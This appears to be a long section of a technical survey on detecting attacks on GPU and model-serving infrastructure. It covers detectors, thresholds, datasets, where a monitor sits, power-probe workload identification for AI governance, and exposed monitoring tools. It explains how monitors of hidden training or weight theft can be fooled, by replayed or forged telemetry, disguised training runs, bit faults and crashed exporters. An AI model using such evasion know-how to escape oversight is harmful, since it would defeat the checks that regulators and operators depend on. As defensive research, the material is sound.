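Operators who have no labels often use an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to points that end up alone after only a few splits. It works best when attacks are rare in the data, because a common attack forms a large group that takes many splits to break up. *Seeing is believing* (2025) runs an isolation forest alongside two other methods to find performance problems on GPUs, because no single detector does consistently well on every type of problem.

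A sequential detector adds up evidence over time, like the e-process for detecting weight theft. One common version updates a total S after each reading:

new S = max(0, S + ln(probability of the reading during an attack / probability during harmless use))

If a detector flags 81% of attack rows and 19% of ordinary ones, each flagged row adds ln(0.81 / 0.19), or about 1.45, to S, and each unflagged row subtracts the same amount. During an attack, S grows by about 0.9 per row on average. With the alarm threshold set at 15, the detector would need about 17 rows, or half a second, to detect an attack, and would average less than one false alarm a day.

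That is much better than six false alarms a second, but it assumes that errors in successive rows are independent. Rows 30 milliseconds apart probably share many of their errors, so S would also rise during harmless periods. A real detector would need a higher limit and more time. This version also requires knowing how the attack affects the readings, so it is less suitable for new attacks than one that only checks for a lasting departure from normal.

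Better algorithms cannot make up for uninformative readings. *eACGM* (2025) compared seven supervised and unsupervised methods on GPU readings taken while several programs competed for the same hardware, and all seven were between 55 and 65% accurate. Without timestamps or addresses, Roy and Minu's three nonlinear classifiers scored within 0.04 percentage points of one another. The algorithm mattered more for Rahman and Tajdari, whose random forest was about eight percentage points more accurate than logistic regression, which can only add up the separate effects of the features.

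### Setting the threshold and retraining

The detector still needs a rule for which scores raise an alarm. Some detectors use a statistical test, such as AdvScan's t-test. Others set the threshold so that a chosen share of harmless recordings would exceed it. These recordings must not be part of the final test. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes setting a threshold on test data as a form of data snooping. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) keeps both the threshold and the choice of model independent of the test period.

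Showing that a detector has a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of harmless data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below f, the operator needs about 3 / f independent harmless cases with no false alarms. A rate of one in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 cases. Recording them from one GPU in non-overlapping 30-second windows would take about 104 days, and neighbouring windows would still not be fully independent.

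A strict threshold also misses milder problems. *Seeing is believing* gives the example of a monitor that reports a slow network only after its speed has fallen by half. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier outputs a probability, so a regulator could choose a low threshold to catch more hidden training, while a cloud provider could choose a higher one to avoid falsely accusing customers.

The readings change when the operator updates a driver, buys different GPUs or deploys another model, so the detector needs new harmless recordings. If an attack is already under way when the operator makes them, the new detector may treat it as normal. Retraining on known attacks helps, but the detector can still miss new ones. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught as few as 6% of runs in some cases when the evaders disguising them had inspected it. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained it on such disguises, it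 caught all of the runs, but a disguise of this kind that was missing from the training data could still succeed more than half the time.

Training is also partly random, so a retrained detector may be worse than the old one even with suitable data. Platte and colleagues trained each configuration repeatedly and found that one did well on average, but its worst 5% of versions performed far worse than random guessing. Operators should therefore test the exact version they will deploy.

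### Combining signals from several layers

Adding a second source of measurements does not always improve a detector. Fard and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the radio measurements and the network records, then averaged their two probabilities. They used only training data to set the threshold so that about 1% of harmless windows would trigger an alarm. At this threshold, averaging reduced the share of attacks detected for five of the seven classifier types they tried.

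| Classifier | Network records only | Radio only | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 62.4% | 93.2% | 68.9% |
| Random forest | 63.6% | 91.6% | 65.9% |
| Transformer | 67.1% | 67.1% | 77.1% |

Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities can weaken a clear warning from one of them. If the radio classifier gives an attack a probability of 0.9 and the network classifier gives it 0.3, the average is 0.6, which may be below the threshold. Averaging helped most when neither source was good enough alone, and it also helped identify the type of attack. However, with only ten splits of 42 recordings, no difference between radio alone and the average was statistically significant.

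Signals from several layers can also help locate the cause of a problem. *KISS* (Chuprov, Reznik and Zatsarenko, 2025) combines the confidence of a model that finds objects in video with measures of network quality, such as packet loss, and alerts from Snort, a program that inspects network traffic. When the model's performance drops, KISS attributes the drop to the infrastructure if the network shows signs of an attack, and to images that somebody has altered if the network looks normal.

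In the first test, Chuprov and colleagues sent 34 short videos across a local network. They flooded the network in some runs and added random noise to the videos in others. They report that KISS classified every attack correctly, but they chose its thresholds after examining results from the same 34 videos. Two of its measures also compare each frame with an undamaged copy, which a live system would not have.

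The paper's published percentages for Snort alerts are about 100 times too high, so the alerts are weaker evidence than those percentages suggest. The table below gives rates recalculated from the reported numbers of alerts and packets.

| Condition | Alerts | Packets | Alerts per 100,000 packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 157,840 | 1.3 |
| Noise added to the videos | 13 | 3,151,939 | 0.4 |
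| Flooding, seven intensities | 107 to 123 | About 3.83 million each | 2.8 to 3.2 |

Flooding clearly produced more alerts than the noisy videos did. The rate without an attack is based on only two alerts, which is too few to distinguish it from the rate during flooding.

A second test used 663 images, 10 with adversarial noise and 15 damaged by flooding. KISS caught all 10 noisy images but raised 98 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms were correct. Its reported accuracy was 85.2%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have reached 98.5%, because only 10 images counted as attacks. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could be as low as about 74%.

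Neither test involved both attacks at once, and the researchers say KISS may be less able to identify the cause in that case. An attacker could cause minor network trouble while sending altered images, so that KISS would attribute the problem to the network.

### Public datasets

Few public datasets record a machine's activity while someone attacks a model running on it. Zoppi and Ceccarelli describe theirs as the first public dataset of GPU activity during image classification. Larger datasets cover network attacks, but those attacks do not target models.

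| Dataset | Contents | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Zoppi and Ceccarelli's recordings | About 10 GB of GPU readings and 130 GB of altered images | Other GPUs, language models, mixed traffic and measurements from other layers |
| CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, used by Roy and Minu | 3.6 million network connections, 20.5% of them attacks | Attacks on models, and different types of attack recorded over the same period |
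| NetsLab-5GORAN-IDD, used by Fard and colleagues | 42 recordings with matching radio and network data | Attacks on models, and more than 10 harmless recordings |

Fard and colleagues had only 10 harmless recordings and could put just one in each test set, which is too few to estimate how often a whole harmless recording would cause a false alarm. In CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, 99.5% of the attack connections outside one category came from a single machine, so a classifier given network addresses could simply learn that machine's address.

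None of the three datasets combines GPU readings, system calls, network traffic and queries from the same model server under attack. A useful dataset would contain many separate recordings of each attack on several machines, interleaved with realistic harmless work. It would also include the session and time of every reading so that others could split the data themselves. Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their test programs, which would let other teams make new recordings on their own GPUs. Queries from real customers would be harder to publish because they contain private information.

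## Where the monitor sits and whether its readings can be trusted

A detector needs trustworthy readings in use as well as in training. An attacker who controls the software that reports a GPU's power can send the detector readings recorded during normal operation, which even a perfect classifier will label as normal. The monitor's position largely determines who could fake its readings in this way.

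### Five positions for a monitor

| Position | What it sees | What it costs | Who could falsify its readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the serving process | Requests, activations, batches and timing | Under 4% overhead for timing probes, more for recording activations | Anyone who takes over the serving program |
| In the host's kernel | System calls, connections and the GPU driver's readings | Processor time for every recorded event, and lost events when the buffer overflows | Anyone with administrator rights on the host |
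| Under the virtual machine | The machine's memory, disk and network traffic, as raw data | The work of turning raw memory into a list of programs and files | The provider, or an attacker who breaks out of a virtual machine |
| On a separate network processor | All traffic through the card and, according to NVIDIA, programs and files too | An extra processor in each server | The card's administrator, or an attacker who exploits a flaw in it |
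| On an external power probe | The current that one GPU draws | A probe, a fast recorder and physical access | Anyone who can reach the probe or its recorder |

Only a monitor inside the serving process can directly observe activations and individual requests, but an attacker who takes over that process also takes over the monitor. A monitor in the kernel, such as an eBPF tracer, stays out of the attacker's control unless the attacker also gains administrator rights. It should send its records to another machine immediately, so that an attacker who gains those rights can falsify later records but cannot retract those already sent.

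The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can normally read a tenant's memory without the tenant's cooperation. It reads raw bytes, so the monitor needs a description of how the tenant's version of the operating system arranges its data to identify the running programs.

NVIDIA sells DOCA Argus, monitoring software for its BlueField network card, which has its own processor. According to NVIDIA, the software identifies the host's Linux version, uses a map of that version to find the right places in memory, and reads them directly. It uses this data to work out which programs are running, which files they use and where they connect. It also checks programs against a list of expected ones and raises an alarm if, for example, a model's container starts a shell.

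NVIDIA claims that monitoring from the card takes no processor time from the host and that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies the card enforces. There appears to be no independent test of either claim. Even if the card is isolated from the host, the host's kernel still writes the memory that the card reads. An attacker who controls the kernel can alter its list of running programs, so the card may read a false list even when it is working correctly.

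The card's view of network traffic is harder to falsify, because stolen weights have to pass through the card whatever the host reports. This still depends on the card being secure, and AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists security updates for BlueField from July.

Management controllers can measure a server's power without the host's help, but running on a separate processor does not necessarily make them safe. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 of them reachable from the internet. Of these, 24,650 gave out data derived from a password before anyone had logged in, which lets an attacker guess the password without triggering failed logins. One controller's login page already displayed a ransom note. An intruder who can install new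 firmware on a controller could presumably change its power readings too.

### Readings from a compromised host

An NVML reading passes from the GPU through a driver and a software library to the monitoring program. This software runs on the host, so anyone with administrator rights can replace part of it with a version that returns invented numbers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) adds that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's own counters, and that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log.

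A better classifier cannot fix the problem of false readings. A one-class detector is especially easy to fool by replaying readings from normal use, because it is trained to accept them. Digital signatures don't help much either, because they show which program sent a reading but not whether the GPU produced it.

An adversary who operates the machine does not need to break in. For example, a company that wants to hide a training run from a regulator already has administrator rights on its own servers.

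NVIDIA (2026) offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, whose agent runs on the host and sends GPU readings to NVIDIA's cloud. The agent is open source, and the service includes attestation, a cryptographic check of the hardware and its firmware. Attestation could reveal altered firmware, but even with genuine firmware, the host can change a reading after it leaves the GPU. The service is for companies that manage their own machines and want to know their true condition, so the design is reasonable as long as no attacker has broken into the host.

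Driver readings are still useful against attackers who don't control the host, such as a customer who sends resource-exhaustion inputs. A power meter outside the server can also expose crudely forged readings. If the driver reports 90 watts while the meter shows the server drawing 300 watts more than that reading could explain, one of them is wrong. To pass this check, an attacker would have to make the hidden job draw about as much power as the job whose readings are being replayed, at the same times.

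Monfared and colleagues study a method that needs no trusted readings. A challenger sends the GPU a puzzle based on a fresh random number and times the answer. In one type of puzzle, the GPU must find an input whose hash is below a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average. A GPU that spends half its time on a hidden job should need about twice as long.

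Solving the puzzle depends on luck, so the times vary widely. They follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean, so the average over n rounds has a relative error of about 1/√n. A hundred rounds would be easily enough to detect a job that doubles the time, but detecting a job that adds only 5% at two standard errors would take about 1,600. Puzzles based on matrix multiplication have steadier times and can use less power, but every puzzle takes GPU time away from paying customers. A slow answer also shows only that something else is running, which is normal on a shared GPU.

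### The external current probe

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026) measured the current drawn by a single NVIDIA H200, using a probe clamped around its power cable. The study sampled the current 10 million times a second in five-second recordings. The 930 main recordings covered 17 language models, in training and in use, and 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle GPU, sorting, and memory copying.

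A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.955, on language models it had not been trained on. Accuracy was still 94.6% at a lower sampling rate of about 38,000 samples a second, because nearly all the signal's power lay below 20,000 cycles a second.

Unlike NVML, the probe provides only one signal, and it cannot measure the GPU's average power because it does not respond to a steady current. The classifier's output is also coarse, since a model is still doing inference when its weights have been altered or when it is processing an attacker's resource-exhaustion input.

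The tests left out two attacks that should be easier to see. None of the non-AI programs mined cryptocurrency or copied data out of the GPU, as a weight thief would, though they did include copying data into it.

The inference recordings were also unusual because the models only processed input text and never generated any. The classifier recognises training mainly by the optimiser update, the step that changes the weights. This step is relatively quiet because the GPU spends much of it waiting for memory. Generating text for one user involves similar waits, so real chatbot traffic might look more like training than these recordings did.

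An operator cannot fool the probe by editing a number in software, but can try to disguise training by changing how it runs. The researchers tried four disguises and measured reductions in training speed of 28% to 69%. They trained the detector on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of training runs for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the other, which mixed small weight updates with large amounts of inference.

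An extra rule that checks for the brief dip in current during an update raised this to at least 98%. The team designed the rule for this disguise, so a new disguise might need another rule. The rule also caused some additional false alarms on recordings that were not used to set its threshold.

The probe also needs protection. The researchers expect that a regulator would need physical access, tamper-resistant equipment and probably a continuous presence on site. They tested only one GPU, so the cost and accuracy of monitoring a data centre with thousands are unknown.

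### Misled and damaged detectors

An attacker may leave the readings alone and either make the malicious program's real activity look harmless or damage the detector. Most of the evidence comes from counter-based detectors for ordinary malware, so the figures are only a rough guide to attacks on models.

In *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020) disguised malware to evade two hardware-based detectors. One detector's precision fell from 75.7% to 54.0%, and the other's from 72.4% to 51.0%. Half of the test programs were malware, so a precision of 50% would mean a harmless program was as likely to trigger an alarm as a malicious one.

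Their defence switches at random between classifiers that use different counters. At best, it restored accuracy to 99.4% of its original level, which was only about 76%. The team calculates that an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the exact combination of counters and classifiers. But the attacker may not need to guess it, because a disguise that works against most of the classifiers would usually succeed despite the random switching.

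Faults can do even more damage. In *Silent Blindness*, Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated single faults in malware detectors built into hardware, such as a stored value with one wrong bit. Ageing, a manufacturing defect or an attacker can cause such faults. The worst fault in one decision tree cut its recall from 97.0% to 36.9%. In a detector that adds up weighted counter values, a single wrong bit reduced recall to zero.

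Decision trees were safer on average. About 5.7% of their faults lowered recall by five percentage points or more, compared with 14.3% for detectors based on weighted sums and similar functions. However, about 70% of the faults in trees changed both recall and the false-positive rate by less than 0.1 points, so a damaged tree can appear to work normally.

Operators could easily overlook a detector that has stopped catching attacks. They rarely know how many attacks there were, so they may take the drop in alarms to mean that fewer occurred. A simple check would be to run recordings of known attacks through the detector regularly.

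Zeraatkar and colleagues examine two defences, bagging and AdaBoost. Bagging trains several classifiers on different samples of the data and gives each an equal vote, so one faulty classifier can rarely change the result. With ten classifiers, bagging reduced the share of serious faults in 26 of 27 comparisons but needed about ten times the chip area. AdaBoost, which gives its classifiers unequal votes, increased the share of serious faults in two comparisons.

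The other defence protects only the most important parts of the detector. In the decision tree, protecting 16 of 115 units would reduce the largest loss of recall from 60.1 to 3.3 points and take up about 35% of the detector's own area. These predictions assume the protection always works, and the researchers have not yet tested them on hardware.

### Monitoring data on the public internet

DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA tool that reads a server's GPU measurements and publishes them at a web address for other monitoring software to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (October 2026) reported that Lava had found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could read the measurements without a login or encryption. The servers published measurements for over 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations.

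The page gives each GPU's exact model, unique identifier, load, memory use, power and errors. Lava also found 12,096 servers that exposed network adapter details through a second tool, Node Exporter. On servers with both tools, the researchers could link GPU activity to the machine's software and network. Exact version numbers help an attacker look up known flaws.

About a quarter of the servers with an open DCGM Exporter also exposed its debugging pages, which an attacker could use to exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it. The attack would leave operators without GPU readings and might slow the model on the same machine. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 and published a fix in July. An attacker who can switch off the monitor doesn't need to fool the detector, so missing readings should also trigger an alarm.

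AMD disclosed a flaw in its exporter, a tool for monitoring GPUs, that could let a remote attacker change a GPU's configuration without logging in. The flaw affects only one way of installing the tool, and AMD considers the practical risk much lower in data centres with strict network controls.

The exposed identifiers can also have political consequences. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava used open exporters to find 32 B300s, chips whose sale to China the United States restricts. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* includes Lava's warning that the machines might be elsewhere, behind a proxy, and that the finding does not prove an export violation.

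Tenants who share a monitoring system can still be exposed to one another when the page is closed to the public. Hedgehog, a company that sells network isolation, describes a provider where a single key to the monitoring database gave access to every tenant's GPU load, project names and logs. The tenants included banks and a national intelligence agency.

Lava's advice is to keep exporters on a private network, restrict who can connect to them, and leave the debugging pages off.

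### Counter access and confidential computing

More detailed readings can reveal the model itself. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues showed that a spy program on a shared GPU could use performance counters to work out internal parameters of another program's neural network. NVIDIA's drivers now reserve these counters for administrators by default. Cloud providers restrict processor counters, which are already noisy, for similar reasons.

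These limits protect tenants from each other but take away some of their defences. A tenant on a shared machine usually cannot run ShadowScope or any other detector that needs detailed counters. The provider could run one for them, but would then hold the readings that the limits are meant to keep from spies.

A regulator's power probe creates the same problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* cites attacks that use physical signals to recover a network's architecture and weights, and others that reconstruct users' text. The regulator could reduce the risk by storing only the classifier's results and by sampling more slowly, since the classifier lost little accuracy at 38,000 samples a second. Nobody seems to have measured how much an attacker could still learn from the slower recordings.

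Confidential computing goes further by encrypting a virtual machine's memory and preventing the host from reading the GPU's memory, so the provider cannot simply copy the weights or the conversations. A monitor in the hypervisor can no longer observe the tenant's programs, and a network card that reads host memory should get only encrypted data. The provider can still measure traffic volume, timing and power from outside.

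The tenant therefore has to run any detailed monitoring inside the protected machine. A malicious tenant gets the same privacy, which makes it harder for a provider to find a cryptocurrency miner or a stolen model. The provider could use attestation to require that every machine starts with an approved monitor, but this would not show that the monitor was still intact after a later break-in.

The protection also has limits against a determined provider. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have broken NVIDIA's confidential computing at low cost, and that NVIDIA does not promise to stop advanced physical attacks. They add that confidential computing does not guarantee a reliable account of how much a GPU has been used, so a regulator could not rely on it alone to rule out hidden training.
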